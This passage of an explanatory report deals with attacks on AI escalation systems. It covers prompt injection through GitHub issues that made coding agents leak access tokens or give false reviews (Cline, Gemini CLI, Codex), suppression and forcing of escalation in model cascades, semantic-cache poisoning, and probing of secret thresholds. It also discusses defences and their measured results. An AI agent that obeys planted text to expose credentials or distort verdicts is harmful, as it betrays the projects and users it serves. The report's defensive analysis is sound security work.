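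Cline confirmed that the intruder used a token it had failed to revoke, and tests in the copied project show that a stranger could have taken control of the agent. How the intruder got the token is less certain. adnanthekhan presumes that somebody exploited the same flaw, and found failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that looked like cache tampering, but says it is unclear whether the tampering began with the issue agent. Cline's emails, as quoted in *Clinejection*, don't explain how the token leaked. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) cites Cline's own post-mortem as an example of prompt injection leading to cache tampering and stolen credentials, which gives adnanthekhan's explanation some second-hand support.

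The unauthorised release appeared eight days after Cline removed the agent. Switching off a trigger stops new attacks but doesn't take back what an attacker has already obtained.

### Similar workflows elsewhere

Other projects shared Cline's design. Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that the security company Aikido found the same pattern in the GitHub project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. In a private copy of the project with test credentials, text in an issue made the agent publish its own access tokens. Google fixed the workflow within four days. Aikido, which sells a product that looks for such flaws, says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies but doesn't name them.

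Microsoft found injection attempts in public projects that used agents from several vendors. In one case, an issue that looked like a feature request led an agent to propose a change that, if accepted, would have stolen the login sessions of visitors to a documentation site. The project was a copy of a larger one, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

Two more reports describe the same route into other systems. *GitLost* (Levi) reports that a public issue could make GitHub's own agent service reveal data from an organisation's private projects. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes an exploit chain that started from the agent that labels issues for OpenAI's Codex and worked towards the package that distributes Codex to its users.

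Attacks are still rare. Nakibly and Babo found 43, or about one in 3.3 million items, although their count leaves out attacks written in plain view, like the title in the Cline tests. More than half targeted agents that sort issues, review changes or run automated tests. Nineteen tried to steal credentials or other secrets, and eight tried to dictate the agent's verdict, for example by telling it that somebody had already approved the issue. When Nakibly and Babo checked in November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online with the hidden text intact, so an agent that reads old issues could come across an attack months after somebody posted it.

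### Gullible agents and open triggers

The fault arguably lies in the agent's obeying planted text, and the trigger is incidental. An agent that never obeyed such text would be safe however easily strangers could call it, and better models seem to be getting closer to this. When Isbarov and colleagues ran attacks on real GitHub workflows, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attempt to steal credentials or distort a review.

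But until an agent resists every attack, the trigger affects how often its weaknesses matter, because it determines who can reach the agent. Daelman notes that, by default, Anthropic's agent for GitHub workflows runs only if the person who triggers it has permission to change the project. Cline had turned this restriction off. If it had been on, a stranger's issue wouldn't have started the agent, even with the same model.

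The trigger also determines when and how often the agent runs. If a planted instruction has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, an attacker who can open 300 issues has a 95% chance of at least one success. A firm can't estimate this risk from the agent's error rate on ordinary cases, because the attacker chooses the cases and can keep changing the text until it works.

The trigger and the code around it determine what text the agent receives and how much authority that text seems to have. Many coding agents load certain files in a project as instructions from its owner. If an outsider proposes a change that includes such a file, the workflow may load the outsider's version before the agent starts its review. Isbarov and colleagues tried to obtain a secret key from Google's agent by putting the same instruction in either the description of the change or an instruction file.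 It failed in all five runs with each of three Gemini models when it was in the description, but succeeded in all five when it was in the file. The workflow presented the file as the owner's, so the agent had almost no means of detecting that it came from an outsider.

Attacks of this kind don't require a language model. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a report in The Register about at least 83 posts to 61 GitHub projects, most of them made within 43 minutes on 1 September. Each post contained a hidden command that would run if an ordinary workflow pasted the text into shell code. The security company Radware found evidence that the commands had run in two cases. Here too, a stranger could start a privileged program and choose some of the text it processed.

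An attacker can force escalation even when the trigger is accurate. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, connected an agent to a decoy, a storage area that no legitimate user has a reason to open, so the trigger should raise few false alarms. But an intruder can set it off at will, and can choose file names and other text that the logs record word for word. Manivannan and Alharthi say that their prototype lacks the necessary protection against this.

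### Limiting who can fire the trigger

Each premise suggests a remedy. The firm can limit who can fire the trigger, remove outsiders' text from what the agent reads, or give the agent fewer permissions. Isbarov and colleagues compared versions of all three on agents that review proposed code changes, using nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks that still worked | Attacks that still worked |
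|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Remove instruction files | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Stop saving the access token with the project files | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Give the agent fewer tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Let the agent comment but not accept changes | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Remove instruction files, stop saving the token and give fewer tools | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
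| The previous three plus trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped every attack because all nine came from outsiders. It wouldn't stop an attack from a trusted account, or one in a file that the project had already accepted. The restriction would also harm a service meant for strangers, such as an agent that sorts bug reports from the public, more than the loss of one ordinary task in five suggests, because the agent would ignore most of the people it was meant to serve.

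Some triggers have no author to check. Anyone who can reach a web application can cause errors, so a rule that only trusted users may start an agent can't easily protect one that starts when errors pile up. Even when a trusted person starts the agent, it may then search for more information and read a stranger's text. Daelman warns that agents remain vulnerable when they gather the text themselves.

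A maintainer could approve each run instead. This stops an attack only if the maintainer notices something wrong, and on GitHub a hidden comment doesn't appear on the page the maintainer sees. Approval also removes much of the speed of automation.

### Removing outsiders' text

Pasquini and colleagues designed AIOpsShield, a defence for repair agents. Before the agent is deployed, AIOpsShield sends the application many bad requests that contain a unique marker, then searches the logs for the marker to find every field that an outsider can fill. Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused several errors.

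With AIOpsShield in place, none of the attacks succeeded. The agent remained about as useful, solving 17 of 36 trial runs on ordinary faults, compared with 18 without the defence. The defence found the fields with the same tool that the attack used to fill them, which makes the perfect result less surprising. An attacker who found a field the tool missed could still get text through. Pasquini and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, since defenders can inspect their own source code.

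*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes a log format that separates untrusted text from the facts the agent needs. No injection succeeded in 50 attacks on each configuration, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Filters that look for suspicious wording did much worse. Two commercial and open-source detectors missed all of the text that Pasquini and colleagues planted, and a third caught 15%. In Shah's tests, Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text outside a log. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, on analysing security logs. Telling the model that log fields were untrusted cut the average success rate of attacks from 26.6% to 17.3%, and adding a keyword filter cut it to 13.2%.

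Removing whole fields works for repair agents because they rarely need a user's exact words, but an agent that sorts bug reports does need them. On GitHub, a project can at least remove comments invisible to people. Removing them stopped all eight attacks that had worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, but it would also break workflows that use hidden comments to coordinate a project's own agents. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 such comments and recommend removing hidden text only when an outsider wrote it. Removing hidden text wouldn't have protected Cline, where the planted instruction could sit in a visible title.

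Another option is to keep the text but label its source. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the program around the agent record where each piece of text came from and how far to trust it. The program must attach these labels itself, because an attacker can write a false source into the text. The program can then refuse a sensitive action that depends on an untrusted source, even if the agent accepted the text as true.

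### Giving escalated runs fewer permissions

Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two", under which a workflow that uses an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted text, have access to secrets or sensitive systems, and change things and communicate with the outside. A firm could apply the rule by giving an agent different permissions depending on what started the run. A run that a stranger can start might only read records and suggest a correction, while one that an employee starts could also make the correction.

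An instruction in the prompt is a weaker limit than a missing permission. When Shah told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, seven of the eight issued the planted command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama 3.3 70B still did so in 30%. Without a tool for running commands, it couldn't have carried out the command in any trial.

Developers can also easily overlook what an agent can reach. Cline's agent had limited access to GitHub, but the shared cache still offered a way to the publishing credentials. Anthropic's agent for GitHub ran shell commands in an isolated environment without its secret key, but Microsoft found that the agent's file-reading tool could still get the key. Anthropic fixed this in May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it. Running the agent on an isolated machine, as Stripe does, can limit the damage from such oversights.

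Fewer permissions can make the agent less useful. One of the five ordinary tasks that Isbarov and colleagues tried needed a shell and failed without one. But not every restriction does this. By default, the workflows saved an access token with the project files, where the agent could read it. Turning this off stopped three of the nine attacks without affecting any ordinary task.

Four of the attacks manipulated the agent's judgement, for example by making it overlook a security flaw. Removing tools didn't stop them, because the agent could give a wrong opinion without using any. Removing its power to accept changes prevented automatic acceptance, but its reviews were still wrong, and a person who relied on them could let the flaw through.

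The invoice firm could block the fraudster's change of bank account by letting the agent only suggest new details, which a clerk would confirm by calling the number already on file rather than one from the invoice. But if the fraudster wants the agent to approve a false invoice, removing permissions won't help unless the firm also takes away the decision it called the agent to make. Code could still refuse any payment above the amount of a confirmed order, whatever the agent concludes.

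## Keeping a case from being escalated

In suppressed escalation, someone deliberately causes a missed escalation by shaping an input so that the case stays with the code. Forced escalation adds an agent run to the log and a charge to the bill, and may set off an alert, but suppressed escalation does none of these. The firm in the invoice example would see only one more completed payment among the thousands its code settles each day.

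Monitoring the escalation rate does little to reveal cases that were kept from the agent. Someone who wants a false invoice paid needs to keep only that one from being escalated, whereas running up costs takes many agent runs. If the code handles five invoices a day that should have gone to the agent, escalations fall from 670 to 665, but the daily count typically varies by about 25 in either direction by chance.

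### Amounts just under a known limit

Suppose the firm adds a rule that sends every invoice above $10,000 to the agent, which compares it with the delivery records. A supplier that knows the rule and wants to overcharge can bill $9,900.

Banks have faced this problem for decades. A 1970 US law required them to report cash transactions above $10,000, and by the mid-1980s criminals were splitting large sums into smaller ones to avoid the reports, a practice known as structuring. Congress outlawed it in 1986. FinCEN, the US Treasury's bureau for financial crime, describes a defendant who told a bank teller he thought the reports covered only amounts over $10,000. The teller replied that the bank filled in the form for anything of $10,000 or more. The defendant then began depositing less than that, but banks reported the run of deposits between $9,000 and $9,900, and a jury convicted him of nearly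 60 felony charges.

In *How strong are international standards in practice* (2025), Nershi looked for this behaviour among customers of cryptocurrency exchanges. Under international standards, exchanges should check the identity of anyone trading 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Some countries required checks only at or above that limit, others required them for every customer, and some had no rule yet. Nershi collected trades from July to early September 2020 and fitted a curve to the number of trades of each size, leaving out trades in the 100 dollars or euros just below the limit. Nershi then used the curve to estimate how many trades would fall in that range if nobody were avoiding the check.

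In five of six comparisons, exchanges that applied the limit had significantly more trades just below it than the curve predicted. Exchanges that checked everyone or had no rule showed no such excess. When the British Virgin Islands introduced the limit during the study, the share of trades just below it rose there but not at unregulated exchanges. Customers avoided the check even though it was free and they had to pass it only once. The method can't distinguish criminals from customers who simply valued their privacy.

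The size of the effect is less clear, but most of the excesses seem to amount to 20% to 80% more trades than expected. Nershi describes them as two to eight times the expected number. However, the paper's formula divides each excess by the expected number in a single ten-dollar bin, and the gap contains ten bins.

Public officials also keep amounts below limits. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform of July 2006. Before then, public bodies had to open contracts to competition. Afterwards, they could invite at least five firms of their own choosing if they expected a contract to cost less than a set amount, which was 20 million crowns (about $1 million) for construction work.

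An earlier version of the study (Palguta 2016) covers more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010. After the reform, there were about 581 more construction contracts just below the limit than a smooth curve would predict, an excess about three times the number expected in that range. There were also 501 extra contracts for services and 282 for goods, whose prices are easier to compare. Together, these made up 11% of all contracts awarded under the simplified procedure. An excess also appears in a comparison with contract values before the reform, so a preference for round numbers can't explain all of it.

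Palguta and Pertold found that the manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners. This suggests that some officials wanted to favour particular firms, although the data don't include the quality of the work or later changes to the price.

The Czech officials could easily stay under the limit because they estimated the contract's value themselves, with no binding standard to follow. A trigger has the same weakness if it tests a number supplied by the person it is supposed to check, such as the amount a supplier puts on an invoice.

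Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, found that officials in Colombia lowered a contract's value or split it into several contracts. The invoice firm could catch splitting by adding up each supplier's invoices over a month, but this wouldn't catch a supplier that billed less than the limit. The length of that period also matters. FinCEN gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on several different days. Banks don't have to add those deposits together for the $10,000 report.

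Staying below a limit doesn't always do harm. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial manipulation of Italian public works contracts by administrations with appointed leaders, but not by those with elected ones. The manipulation reduced the number of bidders and had mixed effects on the discounts they offered, but improved other outcomes. Some officials may have been avoiding a procedure whose burdens outweighed its benefits. If honest suppliers keep their invoices under $10,000 because the agent delays payment on larger ones, the firm may have set its limit too low.

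### Secret limits and random checks

People who know a threshold know which number the trigger checks and how far they can go before it fires. An obvious response is to keep the threshold secret. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) tested whether this had worked at Spar Nord, a Danish bank that flags transactions using confidential limits. They looked for an excess of transactions below the limits among about 50,000 transactions of one type and 250,000 of another, and found none.

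This is some evidence that customers didn't know the limits, but the test could have missed small-scale evasion. When Jensen and colleagues added artificial evasion to simulated data, they always detected it when criminals split up 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, they missed it completely in the smaller dataset and in one of three analyses of the larger one. The method would also miss people who stay far below any plausible limit. Jensen and colleagues warn that secrecy can create a false sense of security, because bank employees have sometimes helped criminals.

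Outsiders may also be able to find a secret limit by trial and error. Suppose a supplier knows the limit is below $100,000 and can tell from the response time whether the agent handled an invoice itself or escalated it. The supplier sends an invoice for $50,000, then one for $25,000 if the first was escalated or $75,000 if it wasn't, and keeps halving the range. After ten invoices, the remaining range is less than $100 wide. All ten invoices can be genuine, so the search need not look suspicious.

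Random checks don't depend on secrecy. The firm could have the agent review 1% of the invoices that the trigger leaves with the code, or about 93 a day, and let a clerk settle any disagreement. That would cost about $47 a day in agent fees, plus the clerk's time on about five disagreements. If a supplier sent 100 false invoices over a year, the agent would have a 63% chance of checking at least one, but it would have only a 1% chance of checking a single large one.

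The firm can improve those odds by sampling more heavily where a supplier would gain most from evading review. If it checks 20% of invoices between $9,000 and $10,000, and a supplier sends ten false ones in that range, there is an 89% chance that the agent reviews at least one. The supplier could bill less than $9,000, but would then gain less from each invoice.

None of these studies compares secrecy with random checks. Keeping a threshold secret costs almost nothing and may stop a one-off fraud that a small random sample would probably miss, but one leak can remove that protection for every later case. Secrecy may also make evasion harder to find, because people who know a threshold tend to crowd just below it, where the firm can look for them, while people who are guessing may spread out.

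### Fooling a model and its decision module together

In *When Efficiency Backfires* (May 2026), Sun, Chen and Li tested suppressing escalation in cascades of language models. In these cascades, the trigger is a decision module, usually another small language model, that reads the question and the first model's answer.

The attacker adds text to the end of the question. A search program builds this text in alternating steps. One step makes the first model more likely to answer wrongly, and the next influences the decision module while trying to keep the answer wrong. The attacker can choose how many of the wrong answers go on to the larger model, from none, which lowers accuracy the most, to all, which raises costs the most.

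Sun and colleagues tested 33 cascades built from 12 language models on nine datasets. The table shows how two of the cascades performed when the attacker tried to keep wrong answers from being escalated.

| | Cascade A, normal | Cascade A, attacked | Cascade B, normal | Cascade B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the cascade | 78.0% | 21.0% | 85.0% | 52.5% |
| Correct answers from the small model alone | 48.0% | 16.0% | 71.0% | 50.0% |
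| Correct answers from the larger model alone | 76.0% | 63.0% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Correct decisions to stop or escalate | 86.5% | 18.0% | 91.5% | 19.0% |
| Average cost, in the paper's units | 10.4 | 9.3 | 41.2 | 18.4 |

In cascade B, the larger model would still have answered 84% of the altered questions correctly, but few of the questions that needed it were escalated. The average cost fell by more than half, so an operator who watched only the bill might have thought the cascade was working better.

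Across all the tests, the attack cut accuracy by as much as 84.6% in relative terms. In separate runs, where the attacker tried to escalate everything, it raised token costs by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. Intermediate settings lowered accuracy and raised costs at the same time. On one set of news headlines, accuracy fell from 78% to 50% while costs rose by 37%.

An attack on only one part of the cascade is weaker because the other part can compensate. If the attack only makes the small model's answer wrong, the decision module may detect the error and call the larger model, which corrects it. If it only manipulates the decision module, the small model may still answer correctly. In cascade A, stopping every normal question at the small model would have left accuracy at 48%, compared with 21% under the joint attack. Two separate attacks can also interfere with each other,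 because text meant for the decision module may restore the small model's right answer. The search therefore favors changes that keep the small model's answer wrong.

Attack text prepared on one cascade also lowered the accuracy of three others, made from commercial models, by 15.5 to 19.5 percentage points. The paper says the attack raised costs in these tests, but its own figures show that costs fell by 15% to 45%. The tests of *RerouteGuard* also included attempts to steer requests towards weaker models.

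Filters that look for odd text caught more attacks only by disrupting more normal use. At its strictest setting, the most effective filter stopped 79% of the altered questions but interfered with 45.5% of normal ones.

An attack on ordinary code also has to make the code produce a wrong result and keep the trigger from firing, but this may not require a search program. A fraudster could copy a real order number and the matching amount onto an invoice for goods that never arrived. The lookup succeeds, the amounts agree, and the code pays the invoice. The percentages from the cascades don't apply here, because how often this attack works depends on which facts the code checks.

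### Steering cases to the wrong expert

In systems that learn to defer, the rejector may choose among several decision-makers. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked the rejector by making small changes to its inputs. One attack is designed to send a case to anyone but the best decision-maker, and the other to send it to a particular one, such as a weak expert or an accomplice who is paid for each case.

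They also developed a defence, SARD, which trains the rejector to make the same choice when an input changes slightly. The table shows the share of correct answers on images in 100 categories for a system with a model and three simulated experts, one of them weak.

| | Normal images | Steered away from the best choice | Steered to the weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
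| SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

The attacks changed only which expert handled each image, without making any expert less accurate, so almost all of the damage came from sending images to the wrong expert. In an invoice system, the equivalent attack would stop the code from passing a bad invoice to the agent, even though the agent is as capable as before.

SARD lost 5.8 points on normal images. On these figures, it gives more correct answers overall only if attackers steer more than about 15% of images away from the best choice, or more than about 10% to the weak expert. The loss was smaller in a test on finding objects in photographs. On a standard score for that task, SARD got 43.9 on normal images, compared with 44.4 for the standard method. Under attack, SARD fell to 39.0 and the standard method to 9.7. A defence can also be worthwhile when attacks are rare if each successful one does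 far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

Montreuil and colleagues measured their results on three datasets, using the two attacks they designed. They also prove a result about training, which minimises a substitute for routing errors, as in Mozannar and Sontag's method. For one such substitute, getting close enough to the minimum leads to the best possible routing, even when an attacker can change each input by a limited amount. The proof relies on assumptions about the rules the rejector can learn and the quality of the underlying model.

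SARD minimises a different, smoother substitute that is easier to work with. For this substitute, the proof gives an upper limit on how far the routing falls short of the best possible, but the limit doesn't necessarily shrink to zero. The proof also doesn't guarantee that any particular image will go to the right expert, and even the best possible routing under attack could be poor.

### False matches in stored answers

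Some systems save money by storing a language model's answers and reusing them for similar requests. An embedding model turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the numbers are close enough to those of an earlier request, the system returns the stored answer. It calls the language model only when it finds no match, so this is a "no rule matches" trigger. A false match is a missed escalation if the language model would have answered correctly.

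An attacker can cause a false match without changing the victim's request. The attacker sends a request that produces a harmful answer, with added text that makes the request's numbers resemble those of a question other people are likely to ask. The system stores the answer. When somebody asks that question, the system matches it to the attacker's entry and returns the stored answer without calling the model.

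Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated this method in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* and called it CacheAttack. They argue that the weakness is inherent in matching by meaning, because the system must treat slightly different requests as the same to save money, whereas a secure identifier should change completely with any change to its input.

The attacker doesn't know the target's embedding model or its threshold, so they search using a public embedding model and judge from the response time whether the target found a match. One version of the attack tests every candidate on the target, but has to wait for old entries to expire between attempts. The other tests candidates on a local copy and uses the target only for a final check.

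With 50 ordinary questions, the two versions of the attack caused false matches 86.9% and 83.1% of the time on an open-source system. The rates were about 78% to 81% on Amazon's commercial service and 87% to 88% on Microsoft's. When the attacker's embedding model differed from the target's, the success rate ranged from 50% to 87%, depending on how similar the two models were.

The attack can do more damage when the stored answer includes an action. In tests with agents that reused earlier tool calls, it caused a false match 90.6% of the time. The agents chose the right tool 8.7% of the time, down from 93.2%, and answered correctly 3.2% of the time, down from 87.0%. This description of the figures under attack follows the paper's discussion, though its formulas define them differently. In a demonstration with a trading agent, a customer asked about market news and the system reused an attacker's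 stored order to sell 5,000 shares.

Zhang and colleagues tested or discussed three defences:

- **Adding secret text to every request before matching** makes it harder to prepare an attack on another model. It lowered the rate of false matches by at most 21 percentage points, so most attacks still worked.
- **Refusing to store requests that contain unlikely text** is less reliable because the search can favour natural wording.
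- **Keeping each user's stored answers separate** stops attacks on other users, but the system then finds fewer matches and saves less money.

Separate storage wouldn't fully protect the invoice firm. Suppose the firm stores the agent's decisions on unusual invoices and reuses them for similar ones from the same supplier. The supplier could submit an unusual but honest invoice, get it approved, and then send a false one with nearly the same wording. Because both come from the same supplier, the firm could reuse the approval for the false invoice.

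### Checking the start of a fresh answer

*LaCache*, by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), adds a check after the system finds a match. A small model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the system reuses the stored answer only if its first 20 tokens are similar in meaning. The attacker can word the planted request in almost any way, but has less control over the stored answer, which must both serve the attack and start like the genuine one.

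Liang and colleagues tested two kinds of attack with two language models and two embedding models. Without LaCache, 79% to 95% of the harmful answers the attacker had planted matched the victim's question, compared with 0% to 4% with it. LaCache also reduced the share of harmless, reworded questions that matched a stored answer from 95–100% to 85–93%. They estimate that it kept 73% to 97% of the computing savings of ordinary storage.

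They also prove that the check catches a false match with high probability, assuming that the harmful answer differs enough in meaning from the genuine one and that the difference appears in the opening tokens. Under these assumptions, the check fails only when the matching method treats two clearly different texts as the same. In their measurements, the answers differed enough in meaning in more than 95% of the pairs from one type of attack.

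An attacker can try to break either assumption. In one test, the attacker planted a request for a complete, normal answer followed by the harmful text. This got past LaCache in 17.0% of attempts. In 29 of the 34 successes, the genuine answer came first, and the harmful text often contradicted it. A person might notice the contradiction, but a program that acts on the last instruction might miss it. In another attack, the attacker supplied false background information in the request, and the model's answer imitated the style of a genuine one. LaCache let through 14% of the harmful answers planted this way.

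Small but important differences can also violate the first assumption. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover subtle misinformation that stays close in meaning to the right answer. Two payment instructions that differ only in one digit of an account number could be an example. The firm should compare such details exactly, even if it matches the rest by meaning.

Attackers who knew about LaCache and tried to satisfy both checks at once succeeded in none of 200 attempts with one method and four of 200 with the other. Neither method put the genuine answer first, so these results are weak evidence of how often the strongest attack would succeed.

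### When a rule catches everything by accident

A mistake can also keep cases from the agent. If a developer puts a very broad rule early in the program, the code may settle every case before it reaches the fallback, as happened at SF Express. In the invoice example, such a rule would reduce escalations from 670 a day to none and raise the daily cost from $3,010 to $10,000. Neither a mistake nor an attack of this kind produces an error message, and both can lower the agent bill.

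An accidental block that stops every case from reaching the agent is much easier to find than an attack. The count of agent runs stays at zero, and a test invoice that should always reach the agent doesn't. An attacker who hides a few invoices leaves the count almost unchanged, and the test invoice still reaches the agent. An accidental block also affects good and bad cases alike, while an attacker chooses the cases where a wrong decision benefits them most. The accidental block can even be harmless or useful if the fallback is worse than the code's default answer.

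A narrower mistake is harder to tell from an attack. Suppose a developer adds a rule that pays any invoice under $200 from an approved supplier, forgetting that it runs before the check for duplicates. Escalations fall slightly, and the firm occasionally pays a small invoice twice. At first this is only a bug, and the amounts on the unchecked invoices look much as they did before. If a supplier discovers the rule and exploits it, its invoices may begin to cluster just below $200.

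## Setting and testing a threshold

The cost rule gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost if the scores are accurate, but it doesn't limit how many cases the code keeps and gets wrong. A firm that wants such a limit can choose its threshold using past cases with known outcomes. Several 2026 papers describe ways to do this with a statistical guarantee.

### Certifying a threshold on labelled cases

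Suppose the firm wants to be 95% sure that the code makes mistakes on no more than 0.5% of the invoices it keeps. The firm collects 3,000 past invoices that weren't used to build the trigger and for which a clerk has established the right payment. Before looking at the outcomes, it lists the thresholds it would be willing to use.

Like Saeed and colleagues, the firm then tests the thresholds from strictest to most lenient. For each, it counts the invoices the code would have kept and the errors among them. It also calculates an upper limit on the error rate, which is the highest true rate that would produce so few errors at least 5% of the time. The figures here are invented.

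| Threshold | Invoices kept | Errors among them | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,500 | 2 | 0.08% | 0.25% |
| 4% | 2,700 | 5 | 0.19% | 0.39% |
| 6% | 2,800 | 8 | 0.29% | 0.52% |

The firm stops at the first threshold whose upper limit exceeds 0.5% and uses the one before it, which is 4%. The 6% threshold may well be safe too, but 2,800 invoices aren't enough to show it. The guarantee costs money because the firm now escalates some invoices below the 6% break-even point.

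A firm that tried many thresholds and kept any that passed would sometimes keep one that passed by luck. Kotte (2026) prevents this in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure, as in the example. Shen tests every candidate but divides the 5% chance of a mistake among them, which makes each test stricter.

Shen used this method, called certified deferral, on the small language models whose stated confidence was a poor guide to their errors. Each certificate used 200 labelled questions. With a 20% limit on errors, the method produced a threshold for only three of 22 pairings of a model with a question set.

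| Model and questions | Share the model may answer | Error rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, school science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, common misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a 10% limit, no pairing passed, not even the one with a measured error rate of 8.1%. A model that is wrong 8% of the time makes about 16 errors in 200 questions. The upper confidence bound on its error rate is then about 12%, which is over the limit. More labelled cases would have helped that model, but most of the others were wrong too often.

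Kotte suggests comparing the overall error rate with the desired limit before calibrating anything. If the limit is 0.5% and the code is wrong on 2% of invoices, even a perfect trigger must escalate at least (2% − 0.5%) / (100% − 0.5%), or about 1.5% of invoices, which is 151 a day. A real trigger must escalate more because it ranks invoices imperfectly.

The best of Kotte's three methods certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit. None of those 80 exceeded its error limit on further cases from the same source.

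### Conformal Cascade

Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, published in July, set the cut-off for a cascade of language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Their method uses conformal prediction, which keeps every answer that looks plausible by the standard of past cases. With 200 labelled questions and a 10% error level, it works as follows:

1. The small model answers each labelled question 16 times.
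2. The right answer to each question gets a score, the share of the 16 replies that gave some other answer.
3. The system sorts the 200 scores from low to high and takes the 181st as its cut-off (90% of 201, rounded up).
4. The small model answers a new question 16 times, and the system keeps every option that scores no higher than the cut-off. If exactly one option remains, the system accepts it. Otherwise the question goes to the larger model, which has its own cut-off.

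Suppose the small model answers A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. A scores 0.375, B scores 0.75, and C and D score about 0.94. With a cut-off of 0.5, only A remains, so the system accepts it. With a cut-off of 0.8, A and B both remain, so the system escalates the question. A stricter error level raises the cut-off, so more options remain and the system escalates more questions.

The guarantee assumes that the new question resembles the old ones. The new question's right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 181 in 201 chance, just over 90%, of meeting the cut-off.

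Each model in the cascade can fail in this way, so the errors can add up. If two models each have an error limit of 10%, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most 20%. To guarantee at most 10% overall, the operator has to set each model's limit to 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover questions on which even the last model leaves several options open. For those, the system picks the most frequent option.

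Dou and colleagues tested two-model cascades from four model families on 18 sets of questions. Their method was more accurate than the best ordinary cascade in 49 of 72 comparisons, tied in six and was less accurate in 17. The differences ranged from 4.6 points better to 4.5 points worse. But they chose the settings for both methods using the test questions, so the results show each method at its best, and a firm couldn't count on matching them.

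The guarantee held. With one family at the 10% level, the right answer dropped out 13.0% of the time on one set and 12.4% on another, above 10% but within the guaranteed limit of 20%. On the other six sets, the rate was below 10%. But sometimes the guarantee held without the small model answering any questions. On MMLU-Pro, a hard set with ten options per question, the small model never narrowed the options to one, so every question went to the larger model.

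Ordinary code would give the same answer 16 times, so this score doesn't work for it. A group of programs that vote, as in PAJAMA, could supply a similar score. Certified deferral is easier to transfer to ordinary code because it works with any score, including an anomaly score.

### What the guarantee averages over

A limit on errors can refer to all cases or only to those the system accepts. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give the example of a model that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong. Its error rate is 20% among accepted questions but only 2% among all questions. For the invoice code, which keeps 93% of cases, the two rates are almost equal. For a rule that settles only a few invoices, a limit on errors as a share of all cases would allow a very high error rate among the invoices it settles.

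They also recommend three separate sets of labelled cases, one for finding candidate thresholds, one for choosing among them and one for certifying the choice. If the chosen threshold fails certification, the system switches to a fallback set in advance. Their main comparison allowed the cascade to accept wrong answers on up to 45% of all questions, so it provides little evidence of how the method would perform under the strict limits that payments would need.

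The conformal guarantee is also an average over all the labelled sets the firm might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that it may not hold for the set the firm has. With an unlucky sample, a threshold meant to fail 10% of the time could fail 12% of the time. Certified deferral allows for this by requiring 95% confidence in the chosen threshold.

An overall error rate can also hide a high rate in one group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied the individual fields that an agent fills in when it uses a tool, such as the account and amount of a payment. Fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of the total in its tests, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields could allow a rate of about 8% in those fields. Similarly, if 5% of the firm's invoices are in foreign currencies, a 0.5% overall limit could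 hide a 10% error rate among them.

Setting a separate limit for each group solves this but requires more data. Under Rahman and colleagues' method, a 1% limit requires at least 99 labelled examples of the group, even if none is an error. The researchers had at most 22 examples of fields containing credentials, so they had to pool these with other risky fields.

### When new cases differ

All these guarantees assume that new cases are statistically interchangeable with the labelled ones. When Shen used thresholds on common misconceptions that had been set on science questions, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

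Drift over time causes similar problems. Kotte set thresholds on the earlier part of two datasets and tested them on the later part. Fixed thresholds exceeded their error limit in 15 of 25 settings, while thresholds that adjusted during testing exceeded it in one of 25. When the test cases came from a different dataset, both kinds failed in 14 of 16 tests.

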